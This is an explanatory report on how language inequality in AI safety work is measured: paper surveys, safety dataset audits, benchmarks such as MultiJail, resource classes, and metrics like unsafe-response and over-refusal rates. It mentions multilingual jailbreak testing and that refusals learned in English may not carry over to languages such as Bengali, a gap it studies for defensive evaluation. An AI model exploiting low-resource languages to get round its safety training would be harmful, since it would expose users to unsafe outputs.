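# Measuring language inequality in AI safety research and evaluation benchmarks

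## What does it mean to measure language inequality in AI safety?

Language inequality in AI safety is the difference between languages in how much work goes into making AI language models safe and in how safely the models behave. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but according to *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), fewer than 100 have enough digital presence to matter in training a modern model. About 90% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers train on, is in twenty languages. Most research on the safety of these models is in English.

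Some researchers measure language inequality by counting papers. Others audit test sets or give one model the same dangerous requests in several languages. These methods measure different quantities, which are easy to confuse.

### Pretraining and safety training

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text from what comes before it, and picks up, to some degree, whatever languages the text contains. Little in this stage teaches it to refuse a request for help with a poisoning. It learns to do so in post-training, when developers tune it on example conversations and then train it to give the responses that human raters, or another model, prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training in which the examples include harmful requests with suitable refusals, and the ratings penalise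 harmful answers.

The range of languages narrows between pretraining and post-training. The Swiss model Apertus is a convenient example because its makers published nearly everything about it, though it covers unusually many languages. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. The post-training data covers 149 languages, counting every kind of example, not only those about safety.

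In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that a model acquires its multilingual ability in pretraining and that later safety training fails to regulate that ability properly. Mustafa and Wu (2026) describe the same mismatch in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, noting that safety training still relies mostly on English datasets. A model may therefore understand a question in Bengali well enough to answer it but have seen few Bengali examples of what it should decline. Researchers have to test whether refusals learned in English carry over to Bengali, because they may or may not.

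### The tools of a safety test

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, so researchers can use it to compare two models, or one model in two languages. For the benchmark MultiJail, Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine other languages, including Bengali.

A red-teaming dataset is a collection of prompts written by people or programs to provoke unsafe behaviour, so that developers can find and fix it. The dataset doesn't need to include a scoring rule. In practice, the categories overlap. For example, 300 of MultiJail's 315 prompts come from a red-teaming dataset that the AI company Anthropic released.

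A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as filters and gives Llama Guard as an example. A company can use one to check the prompts sent to its chatbot, the chatbot's responses, or both. Testing only the chatbot's underlying model therefore leaves out part of the system that users interact with. Guard models also work better in some languages than in others.

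An LLM judge is a large language model that scores another model's responses in place of a person. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the procedure, in which the researcher gives the judge the original request, the response and usually some scoring instructions, and the judge returns a label, a score or a ranking. Judges are cheap, which matters when a study produces thousands of answers in ten languages, but they add a source of error that varies by language. For MultiJail, Deng and colleagues ran each answer through Google Translate and had GPT-4 label the English version, so a Bengali result depends on the translator and the judge as well as the model being tested.

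Researchers usually summarize the judge's labels as an unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. Papers also call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate, and some report the reverse, a safety or harmlessness score on which higher is better. Deng and colleagues sort answers into safe, unsafe and invalid (irrelevant or incoherent), then divide the unsafe answers by all answers. Counting invalid answers in the total can make a model look safer in a language simply because it is bad at that language. For example, if a model receives 300 harmful prompts in Bengali and gives 210 safe answers, 30 unsafe ones and 60 invalid ones, its unsafe-response rate is 10%, but it would be 12.5% if the invalid answers were excluded.

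Over-refusal, the opposite error, is refusing or blocking a harmless request. A model that refused every message in Bengali would have an unsafe-response rate of zero in that language but would be useless in it. A benchmark with only harmful prompts cannot detect over-refusal, so it also needs harmless prompts, preferably ones that look a little alarming.

### Three gaps, with Bengali as the example

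Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, by Mustafa and Wu's figure, yet researchers commonly class it as low-resource. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. (Labelled data is text that people have annotated for some task, for instance by marking which messages are hateful.)

The **research gap** is the difference between languages in how many safety papers study them. Measuring it requires deciding which papers concern safety and which languages each one studies. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) took papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics between 2020 and 2024 and kept those with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They discarded the 28% that were not about safety and listed the languages in the rest by hand, checking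 the datasets when a paper named no language. In a count like this, a paper wholly about Bengali adds as much to Bengali's total as a paper that runs a single experiment in thirty languages including Bengali. Yong and colleagues therefore also record, for each language, the average number of languages covered by the papers that include it.

The **coverage gap** is the difference between languages in how many safety datasets and benchmarks include them, and how well. How well a language is covered is hard to measure, because a simple count gives a translated benchmark the same weight as one written in the language. MultiJail's Bengali prompts, for example, were translated from English. For BengaliMoralBench, which Mustafa and Wu describe in their review, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items themselves, on matters such as good manners during power cuts and the distinction between zakat (the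 alms that Islam requires) and voluntary charity.

The **safety gap** is the difference in how safely the same model behaves in two languages. If r is the unsafe-response rate, the gap for Bengali against English is r(Bengali) − r(English), with the model, prompts and scoring held as constant as translation allows. Some papers report the ratio instead, which can make the same result sound much worse. For example, a model that answers 1% of harmful requests in English and 4% of the same requests in Bengali has a gap of three percentage points, but a ratio of four. Over-refusal rates can be compared in the same way, and a model can do better in Bengali on either unsafe responses or over-refusal while doing worse on the other.

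The research gap and the coverage gap describe what researchers have done, but the safety gap describes a particular model, so "the safety gap for Bengali" has no definite meaning unless the model is named.

### The six resource classes

Studies of all three gaps often group languages by how much data exists for them, usually following Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They plotted 2,485 languages by how much unlabelled text and labelled data each had. They counted Wikipedia pages for unlabelled text and, for labelled data, datasets in the catalogues of the LDC and ELRA, two organisations that distribute language data. They then divided the plot into six classes and described each in words, without numerical cut-offs.

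| Class and nickname | What its languages have | Example | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | Virtually no unlabelled text and no labelled datasets | Dahalo | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled datasets | Cherokee | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets and a community working on more | Zulu | 19 | 300 million |
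| 3, Rising Stars | A strong web presence, but too little labelled data | Bengali | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4, Underdogs | About as much unlabelled text as class 5, but less labelled data | Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, Winners | A dominant online presence and heavy investment by industry and governments | English | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The classes are convenient but rougher than their numbering suggests. Joshi and colleagues count each dataset as one unit, whatever its size. The results also depend on the choice of catalogue. When Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, rebuilt the plot and added datasets from the public repository Hugging Face, 87 languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Azerbaijani went from class 1 to class 4. They also found Sinhala in the original list twice, in class 0 under that name and in class 1 as "Sinhalese". Languages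 in the same class can also be in very different situations. Class 1 includes both Gujarati, which has 56 million native speakers and is available in Google Translate, and Gorontalo, which has one million speakers and is not. Zamir and colleagues point out that the scheme predates the era of large language models, and they propose four tiers based on the number of words in a recent web collection.

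Whether Bengali counts as low-resource depends on the definition. Deng and colleagues call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, which includes Bengali. *MLAIRE* (2026), a study of multilingual search, treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource and class 3 as mid-resource, which would make Bengali mid-resource. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) also lists it as mid-resource. Readers therefore have to check a paper's definition to know whether a claim such as "models are less safe in low-resource languages" applies to Bengali, which has 230 million speakers.

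### Scarcity of data, of evaluation and of institutions

Language inequality is hard to measure partly because "low-resource" can refer to several kinds of lack. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers that use the term and found little agreement on what it means. Lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, but the criteria also included too few speakers or linguists, missing software, poverty, and communities having no say in what developers build for them.

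For safety testing, Mustafa and Wu reduce this to three kinds of scarcity. Data scarcity is a shortage of text for pretraining and fine-tuning, which researchers usually measure by a language's share of Common Crawl or its number of Wikipedia articles. Evaluation scarcity is the absence of benchmarks designed for the language. Institutional scarcity is a shortage of research infrastructure, annotators, and community members who help build the tests.

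Each can occur without the others. Mustafa and Wu use Bengali as their example of data scarcity in a widely spoken language, but they also name it, with Arabic and Indonesian, among the languages with the most extensive benchmarks written by native speakers. They note that such benchmarks tend to appear where institutions have invested in them. The distinction matters in practice because crawling more web pages doesn't help a language that mainly lacks trained annotators.

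Evaluation scarcity, a lack of evaluations in one language, differs from the closely related coverage gap, which compares two languages. A language whose only benchmarks are ten translated from English has a small coverage gap by a simple count, but it has no benchmark designed for it.

### Why one measure does not imply another

Researchers can publish papers on a language without producing tests that others can use. Ranathunga and de Silva found that only five of 56 papers presenting new datasets at a 2022 conference on language resources had placed their data in a public repository. Most of the others had used personal repositories, where data is harder to find. The sample covers language technology in general, but nothing suggests that safety datasets are different. Conversely, a single paper can introduce a benchmark in thirty languages, which raises coverage in all of them but adds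 little to the count of papers.

Coverage of a language does not determine how safe a model is in it either. A benchmark records behaviour, and improves it only if a developer runs the test and acts on the result. Yong and colleagues reprint an example from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which tested models that are now old. ChatGPT scored 99.0 for harmlessness in English and 62.6 in Bengali, Google's PaLM-2 scored 89.7 and 78.1, and the open model Vicuna scored 94.0 and 18.4. The gaps are about 36, 12 and 76 points. The research literature and benchmarks for Bengali were the same for all three models, so nobody could have used them to predict which model would have which gap.

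A small safety gap between English and another language is weak evidence that anyone has worked on safety in that language. Refusals learned in English may have carried over, or the model may write nonsense in Bengali, for example, or refuse nearly everything. It may also be just as unsafe in English, since two equally bad rates give a gap of zero.

Resource class measures the data available for a language, and Mustafa and Wu caution that it does not strictly track safety performance. If no benchmark includes a language, its safety gap is unknown, and any figure for it is inferred from another quantity or another language.

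## Which languages do AI safety papers study?

AI safety papers study English far more than any other language. The main evidence is Yong and colleagues' survey of papers from Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences and workshops. By their yearly counts for 2020 to 2024, 169 safety papers studied only English and 49 studied at least one other language. Chinese came second, appearing in about a tenth as many papers as English.

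In this survey, the language gap in the number of papers grew quickly, but the share of papers that study only English shows no clear trend. Later researchers have concluded from the survey that the research gap is growing. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it for a "persistent and growing language gap".

### The survey's method

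Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they believed those venues publish more linguistically diverse work than the big machine-learning conferences (ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML). If they are right, their figures understate how much English dominates safety research as a whole.

Their keyword search found nearly 300 papers. They discarded the 28% that were unrelated to safety and sorted the rest into six topics: jailbreaking attacks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals), toxicity and bias, factuality and hallucination, privacy, policy, and alignment. "Safety" in this count therefore covers much more than whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. For example, two of the papers they commend for studying a single language closely are about disinformation on Bulgarian social media and offensive language on Nepali social media.

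To check their own consistency, four pairs of annotators each labelled a batch of 20 papers twice over. For the questions with fixed answers they report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of papers on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa averaged 0.83 for the topic, 0.81 for whether a paper covers any language other than English, and 0.80 for whether it names its languages. Agreement on the list of languages was 0.96, measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of languages on both annotators' lists divided by the number on at least one. This score is high partly because most papers cover only English, and two annotators who both write just "English" score 1.

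These scores are good by the standards of the field, but the survey's counts are small enough for the remaining errors to matter. If the batches had the same mix of papers as the whole survey, a kappa of 0.81 means two annotators agreed on about 93% of papers. At that rate, they would disagree on about 14 of the 218 safety papers, of which only 49 include another language. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out in the totals.

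Yong and colleagues also published their annotations, a file of 310 rows that lists each paper's year, topic and languages. Removing 28% of those rows would leave about 223 papers, close to the 218 in the yearly counts.

### Differences and shares

The last two columns of this table follow from the yearly counts that Yong and colleagues report.

| Year | English only | At least one other language | Difference | Share with another language |
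|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 23% |

The claim that the gap has widened is based on the difference in counts, which rose from 5 papers to 83. But this difference grows with the field unless the share of papers that include another language rises. If N is the number of papers in a year and s is that share, the difference is N(1 − 2s). With s fixed at 23%, ten times as many papers give ten times the difference. The difference would have stayed at 5 in 2024 only if 74 of that year's 153 papers (48%) had included another language.

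The shares show no decline. Because the early years have very few papers, we pooled them, which gives 19% (6 of 31) for 2020 to 2022, compared with 23% (43 of 187) for 2023 and 2024. This is at most a slight rise. The yearly figures cannot establish a trend in either direction, since a single paper changes the 2020 share by about 14 percentage points.

Yong and colleagues' data do not support their claim that the increase is "disproportionately concentrated in English-only research". Between 2023 and 2024, the number of English-only papers grew 4.5-fold and the number of other papers grew 4.4-fold. Papers that studied another language made up 14% of the total at the start of the period and 23% of the increase over the whole period.

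The counts are the better measure of how much has been learned about jailbreaks in English and in other languages, because knowledge accumulates and 83 extra papers in one year add a lot of it. The shares are more useful for judging whether researchers are changing what they work on, and they stayed roughly the same over four years while the field grew more than twentyfold.

The same problem affects the comparison between topics. Yong and colleagues find the largest disparities in alignment and jailbreaking, but alignment is partly a catch-all category that includes papers spanning several other topics. They also report almost no multilingual work on privacy and policy. If so, those two topics have the highest proportion of English papers, although the gap in the number of papers is smaller than in alignment and jailbreaking.

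### Languages studied alone and in groups

The survey's chart of individual languages lists only about forty, including Swahili, Zulu and Afrikaans. It omits Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic, which each have tens of millions of speakers.

Most of these languages appear mainly in papers that cover many at once, which Yong and colleagues describe as being "studied in herds". Their extreme example is Afrikaans, which appears in only one paper, and that paper covers about 30 languages. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish also appear mainly in multilingual studies. A paper on 30 languages has little room for what is peculiar to each one, such as a slur that a translated test would miss.

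However, the measure behind this finding exaggerates it. The measure is the average number of languages in the papers that include a given language, so a paper with 30 languages counts toward 30 averages, while a paper with one language counts toward one. Suppose that ten papers each study a different language, and an eleventh covers those ten languages and twenty more. Ten of the eleven papers study a single language, yet the average is 15.5 for each of the ten languages and 30 for each of the others, so all thirty seem to be studied in large groups.

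In their survey, Yong and colleagues report that 19.2% of multilingual papers and 25.0% of papers on a single non-English language appeared at workshops. Given a total of 49 such papers, these percentages would be consistent with about 26 multilingual papers, five of them at workshops, and about 24 single-language papers, six of them at workshops. If so, nearly half of the papers that cover languages other than English study just one language. Still, any particular language, such as Bengali, has few or no papers devoted to it.

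The same arithmetic weakens the survey's finding about workshops. Yong and colleagues calculate that papers on a single non-English language were 46% more likely to appear at workshops than English-only papers, of which 17.0% did. In their preprint, they took this to suggest that non-English work faces a higher barrier at prestigious conferences. In the published version, they give that as one possible reason and add that workshops may be better at fostering new areas of research. But if there are only about 24 papers on a single non-English language, about six appeared at workshops, compared with four at the English-only rate. A difference of two papers is too small to show whether non-English work faces a higher barrier. Rejected submissions would be better evidence, but Yong and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could not include them.

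### The Bender rule

About half of the English-only safety papers (50.6%) never mention that they study English. All of the papers on other languages name them.

The Bender rule is "always name the language(s) you're working on". The linguist Emily Bender urged her colleagues to do this in 2011. Several people independently named the rule after her in 2019, and she gave its history that year in The Gradient's *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*. She argues that a result with no language attached looks like a result about language in general. English is unusual in several ways that make it easy for computers to process: it has fairly fixed word order, few forms of each word, spaces between words and a huge supply of text. A method that works on English may depend on any of these.

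She also describes a feedback loop in peer review, in which reviewers tend to treat work on other languages as "language specific" and so less important, while they accept work on English as general. This gives researchers a reason to stay with English.

Safety researchers have a further reason to name the languages they test. If a paper reports that a defence blocks 95% of jailbreaks but does not say that every prompt was in English, a developer may rely on the defence for a product in Indonesia. Yong and colleagues also argue that readers need to know in which languages researchers have checked a finding.

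Safety researchers are probably no worse at naming the language they study than other NLP researchers. *Do we Name the Languages we Study?* (Ducel, Fort and colleagues, 2022) examined 420 papers from ACL's main annual conference, ten for each year from 1979 to 2020. Of these, 55% named the language, 13% had no need to (theoretical papers, for example), and 32% should have but didn't. Excluding the papers that had no need to, 37% failed to name the language. The safety figure looks higher only because it is a share of English-only papers; as a share of all 218 safety papers, it is about 39%.

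At LREC, a conference devoted to language resources, Ducel and colleagues found that only 8% of papers failed to name a language when they should have, so the rate of omission varies a good deal between communities. At both conferences, when the researchers could identify an unnamed language, it was English.

An automatic search for language names would overstate the share of safety papers that go beyond English. It would find all 49 such papers among the 218, but only about half of the other 169, because the rest name no language. It would therefore put the share at about 37%, when the true figure is 22%. Yong and colleagues avoided this error by checking datasets by hand, which is slow and one reason such counts are rare.

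Even careful counts can disagree because they use different units. In The Gradient, Bender lists earlier surveys of ACL conferences, including two of the 2008 meeting. Her own puts English at 63%, while Sabrina Mielke's puts it at 87%, because Bender counted studies of a language and Mielke divided by the number of papers. Mielke's figures for 2004, 2012 and 2016 are 87%, 86% and 90%. Yong and colleagues' chart shows English in roughly 190 of the 218 safety papers, or about 87%, including multilingual ones. Safety papers from 2020 to 2024 therefore used English about as often as computational linguistics papers had over the previous two decades.

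### Square one bias

Given that similarity, the research gap may have nothing to do with safety. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022), in *Square One Bias in NLP*, offer an explanation that would apply to any specialty within natural language processing (NLP), the field that ACL conferences serve. They argue that researchers share a picture of the typical experiment, which trains a standard model on labelled English data and tries to maximize accuracy. They call this square one. Researchers who try something new usually depart from it in only one way, for example by studying many languages but measuring only accuracy, or by studying fairness but only in English. Square one bias is the resulting neglect of work that departs from it in two ways at once.

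They read 461 papers presented as talks at the main ACL conference in 2021 and recorded whether each contributed to multilinguality, fairness, efficiency or interpretability (explaining why a model gives the output it does). More than half contributed to none of the four, and only 6.1% contributed to two or more. Most of that 6.1% combined efficiency with another topic. Less than 1% of all the papers, so at most four, combined two or more of the other three topics. If researchers chose these topics independently of each other, the separate rates (13.9% for multilinguality, 6.3% for fairness and 11.7% for interpretability) would produce about 15 such papers. Square one bias would explain the shortfall, but so would a simpler division of labour between specialists.

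Safety was not one of the four directions, but the idea extends easily to it. A researcher who studies jailbreaks has already left square one by asking about something other than accuracy. Studying jailbreaks in Bengali as well means finding annotators and translators, and reviewers may not give much extra credit for the work.

As a baseline, Ruder and colleagues found that 69.4% of the 2021 papers evaluated only on English, compared with 78% of safety papers in the survey. The 2021 figure is lower because it includes 58 papers from the track on machine translation and multilinguality, none of which was English-only. Without that track, it is 79%. In the dialogue systems track, the closest to chatbots at the time, it was 90.5%.

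The comparison is rough, because the 2021 figures come from one conference and 70% of the safety papers date from 2024, but it does not suggest that safety researchers neglect other languages more than the rest of the field does. If the whole field's incentives are the cause, a call for more multilingual safety papers will meet the same resistance as earlier calls for more multilingual papers in general.

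### Papers outside the survey

The survey measures the keyword filter's false positives, the 28% of papers that turned out to be irrelevant, but not its false negatives, the safety papers whose abstracts contain neither "safe" nor "safety". The filter could easily miss a paper on hate speech in Hindi or gender bias in Turkish. Yong and colleagues regard the two words as a good proxy for the range of safety work, but the research gap could be larger or smaller than they found if the missing papers cover a different mix of languages.

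The filter may make the field look more English than it is, because researchers who work on toxicity in other languages may use the word "safety" less often. Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed 43 papers on safety beyond English, with "toxicity detection" and "bias mitigation" among their search terms, and found that toxicity was the most common concern. The filter may also exaggerate the field's growth, since some researchers who would have written "toxicity" in 2020 probably wrote "safety" in 2024. Reading a random sample of ACL abstracts that contain neither word would show how much the filter misses.

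The choice of venues probably has the opposite effect. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, NLP and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Machine-learning conferences published 76.5% of them and ACL conferences 21.1%. Silva classed 2,182 papers as safety research, ten times as many as in the ACL survey, despite using a narrower definition that counts discrimination as an ethics topic. The study is about the treatment of race and codes papers by subject, method and evidence, so it shows the size of the literature but not which languages the papers study.

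A count of ACL papers may not represent the whole safety literature. If, for illustration, one safety paper in four appeared at an ACL venue, and 23% of those but only 5% of the rest included a language other than English, the share for the whole literature would be 9.5%, less than half of what the survey suggests. No one has counted the languages in safety papers at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, so the real share could be higher or lower than 9.5%.

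Much safety research never appears at a conference. AI companies publish reports on their own models, which Yong and colleagues tally separately, and researchers post experiments and arguments on sites such as the Alignment Forum. Silva describes the AI safety community as having developed mainly outside universities. Of the 43 papers reviewed by Krasnodębska and colleagues, 13 were preprints not presented at any conference and three were from ICLR. Posts on alignment forums are mostly in English and, as far as one can tell without a count, mostly about models prompted in English, so including them would probably widen the gap.

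The choice of keyword and the choice of venues therefore bias the estimate in opposite directions, by unknown amounts. English would still dominate after any plausible correction, because it leads Chinese by ten to one. The estimate that 22% of papers include a language other than English is much less certain, and it covers only ACL venues.

### The language of the paper itself

All of these surveys classify papers by the language they study, not the language they are written in. A paper on jailbreaks in Bengali at an ACL conference is almost certainly written in English, and it rightly counts as research on Bengali. A paper on the same subject in a Bengali-language journal would appear in none of the surveys.

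Lemofouet and colleagues set out to review safety training in low-resource languages, especially African ones. They followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for reporting which studies a review includes and why. They searched Semantic Scholar, arXiv and OpenAlex and found about 1,500 records, or 1,300 without duplicates. A program filtered these by date and keywords, which left 242. Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, compared each title and abstract with the review's criteria and kept 70. After two rounds of checking by hand, the researchers kept 50.

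One criterion was that a paper be "Written in English". We cannot tell how many papers this excluded, because the search terms were also English and would have found few papers in other languages. The keyword filter made the biggest cut, from 1,300 records to 242. Lemofouet and colleagues acknowledge that their review may not fully represent locally published research. They could hardly have read papers in every language, but restricting the review to English means it cannot show what speakers of neglected languages have published in those languages.

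The omission matters most for Chinese. China has many large AI developers, and its researchers publish in Chinese journals as well as at international conferences. Krasnodębska and colleagues searched Google Scholar with English terms, and Silva and the ACL survey cover conferences that publish in English. The finding that Chinese gets a tenth as much attention as English therefore applies only to papers written in English. The true gap must be smaller, but nobody can say by how much without a count of Chinese-language papers.

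### Counts for 2025 and 2026

The ACL survey stops at the end of 2024, just before safety research expanded again. According to Silva, safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Based on the number of papers accepted each year, that is about 35 safety papers in 2020 and 1,290 in 2025, so about 59% of the study's 2,182 safety papers are from its last year.

The more recent reviews don't update the language count. The review by Krasnodębska and colleagues covers work up to June 2025 and shows research beyond English increasing from late 2023, but it counts languages by dataset and has no English-only papers for comparison. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, published as late as 2026. They excluded studies of English alone, yet English was still the most common language in every category of research they examined, probably because researchers who test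 a low-resource language usually test English alongside it as a baseline. Because they chose papers for their attention to low-resource languages, their sample can't be used to estimate the share of all safety papers that consider those languages. It is unknown whether the share of about 23% held in 2025 and 2026.

### Publishing the language field

To keep the count current, Yong and colleagues propose that the ACL publish, with its proceedings, the languages that authors report studying when they submit papers. Authors can already enter these languages in a private field on OpenReview, the submission website. If the field were public, anyone could count languages by year without reading hundreds of papers. The count might also include English for papers that don't mention it in the text, since an author could still have selected it on the form.

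The field would need a clear label, because the ACL Anthology, the association's public archive, already has an entry called "Language" that could mean either the language a paper studies or the language it is written in. That entry is blank in the record for the survey by Yong and colleagues. Authors might also fill in the form carelessly, and someone would still have to decide which papers concern safety.

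Publishing the field would not cover company reports, forums or journals in other languages. The machine-learning conferences would have to collect the same information themselves. A count would add most there, because they publish more than three times as many papers as the ACL conferences and nobody has yet counted the languages in their safety research.

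## Which languages do safety datasets and benchmarks cover?

Most safety datasets contain only English. The rest mostly cover Chinese and a few widely spoken European and Asian languages, and the great majority of the world's languages have no safety dataset. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78%) are in English only and ten are in Chinese only. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one single-language dataset each, and the remaining 16 datasets combine English with at least one other language.

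By this count, 22% of safety datasets include a language other than English, almost exactly the share that Yong and colleagues found among safety papers. However, the two figures are not independent, since 68 of the 144 datasets appeared at ACL venues and some of the same papers are probably in both counts.

### How the audit found its datasets

Röttger and colleagues put a list of 44 datasets on a website and advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, which brought in 51 more. They then found another 49 by following the references in the papers behind those 95. They didn't use a keyword search because it would return thousands of results and still miss datasets whose papers never mention "safety". They accepted any dataset on GitHub or Hugging Face that a researcher could turn into prompts, on subjects from gender bias to jailbreaking.

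This method avoids the keyword problem in the survey of ACL papers. But if Chinese or Indonesian researchers share a dataset on a local platform and English-language papers don't cite it, neither step is likely to find it. Of the 20 organisations that produced the most datasets in the audit, 16 are American. Röttger and colleagues think this concentration partly explains the dominance of English. That is plausible, but the search method may have contributed to both patterns.

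### Datasets that developers use

Röttger and colleagues also checked which datasets developers mention when they release a model. They took the 50 entries ranked highest in July 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. These entries came from 29 releases. Developers reported some quantitative safety testing for 16 of these releases, and results on at least one open dataset for 13.

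Developers used only 14 open datasets across the 29 releases. The most used was TruthfulQA (eight releases), which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, followed by BBQ (six), which tests for social bias. ToxiGen, RealToxicityPrompts and Anthropic's red-teaming dataset each appeared in three releases, and all five datasets are in English.

These figures are more than two years old and may understate how many languages developers tested at the time. In 11 of the 16 releases with safety results, developers used their own undisclosed datasets, which could have been in any language.

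### One dataset with 106 languages

A single dataset accounts for most of the languages that safety datasets cover. According to an audit by Röttger and colleagues, a dataset by Jin and colleagues covers 106 languages, while the other 143 datasets together cover 31. The Jin dataset is therefore the only one in the audit for at least 75 languages.

Multilingual Trolley Problems, a dataset by Jin and colleagues, consists of moral dilemmas about whom to save, machine-translated from English. It can be used to test whether a model's moral preferences change with the language of the question, but not whether the model would help someone build a bomb or encourage a user to harm themselves.

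The same dataset probably accounts for most of the languages in the other main audit, by Krasnodębska and colleagues. They found 111 languages in the datasets they reviewed, but one dataset alone covers 107. This is probably Multilingual Trolley Problems, which their appendix lists with 97,520 entries. That is exactly 920 for each of 106 languages, so the 107th is presumably the English original.

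A more robust measure would count only the languages that appear in at least two datasets, or leave out translations that nobody has checked. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog each appear only once.

### Coverage by resource class

In the 43 studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18. Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, German, Korean and Portuguese complete the top ten. Bengali is not among them, although it has several times as many native speakers as Italian.

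They also report the percentage of datasets that include at least one language from each of Joshi and colleagues' resource classes. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of datasets only if the total is 39, not 43. For example, 3 out of 39 is the reported 7.7%, but 3 out of 43 is 7.0%. The table therefore gives counts out of 39, along with the number of languages in each class.

| Resource class | Languages in the class | Datasets with at least one of them (of 39) | Share |
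|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 35 | 89.7% |
| 4 | 18 | 27 | 69.2% |
| 3 | 28 | 19 | 48.7% |
| 2 | 19 | 11 | 28.2% |
| 1 | 222 | 8 | 20.5% |
| 0 | 2,191 | 3 | 7.7% |

The percentages understate the inequality between individual languages, because a dataset counts towards class 0 if it includes any of 2,191 languages, but towards class 5 only if it includes at least one of seven. The audit found 111 languages in total, so more than 2,000 class 0 languages must be missing from all the datasets it examined.

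### Single-language datasets in the second audit

Krasnodębska and colleagues say they "omitted papers that focus on only one language" because such papers resemble the others in method and findings. However, their eligibility criteria allow studies of "one or more languages", and their chart of languages per dataset shows ten datasets that cover only one language, which is the most common number. Their appendix includes ChineseSafe and CHiSafetyBench, which are only in Chinese, and FrenchToxicityPrompts, which is only in French.

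Perhaps they applied the exclusion to only some papers in the final screening, when they cut 68 studies to 43. If so, the audit undercounts the languages that have their own benchmark. Röttger and colleagues' figures also suggest an undercount. Of their 31 datasets that are not English-only, 15 (48%) cover a single language, compared with about a quarter in the second audit.

### Why the audits' percentages can't be compared

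In the first audit, 129 of 144 datasets (89.6%) include English. In the second, 89.7% include a class 5 language. The figures are nearly identical by coincidence, since they measure different things. Röttger and colleagues started from all open safety datasets, most of which are only in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues excluded English-only studies, so their figure measures how often researchers who look beyond English include a class 5 language. It would be higher if they had kept the English-only datasets, because English is a class 5 language.

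The audits also differ on whether datasets had to be publicly available. Röttger and colleagues required a public download, but five of the 22 datasets with Chinese in the second audit were never released. Those five are evidence that someone tested a model in Chinese, but other researchers cannot use them to repeat the test. The samples also overlap, because Krasnodębska and colleagues took 19 candidate papers from Röttger and colleagues' references.

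### Current benchmarks

Researchers use different criteria to choose languages for a benchmark. For XSafety, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, chose ten widely spoken languages in which models could already chat competently. The competence requirement excludes the languages that models handle worst. For MultiJail, Deng and colleagues chose three languages from each of three resource levels, plus English. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, used the same levels to classify their 12 languages, which include Hungarian, Serbian and Malay.

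Some more recent benchmarks focus on a region or a single language. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) covers English and seven Southeast Asian languages, including Burmese and Tagalog. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covers 12 South Asian languages, *UbuntuGuard* (2026) covers African languages, and *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) covers only Albanian. *LLMs Lost in Translation* introduced M-ALERT, which has 75,000 prompts but covers only English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

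The table compares eight benchmarks. Where a total is the only published figure, the number of prompts per language is an average.

| Benchmark | Year | Languages | Prompts per language | Origin of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 2023 | 10 | 315 | English, with translations by native speakers |
| XSafety | 2023 | 10 | 2,800 | Mostly Chinese, with machine translation that professionals corrected |
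| RTP-LX | 2024 | 28 | about 1,360 | English, with transcreation |
| LinguaSafe | 2025 | 12 | about 3,750 | A mixture of native text and translated or transcreated English |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 2025 | 17 | 1,725 | English, with machine translation that people partly checked |
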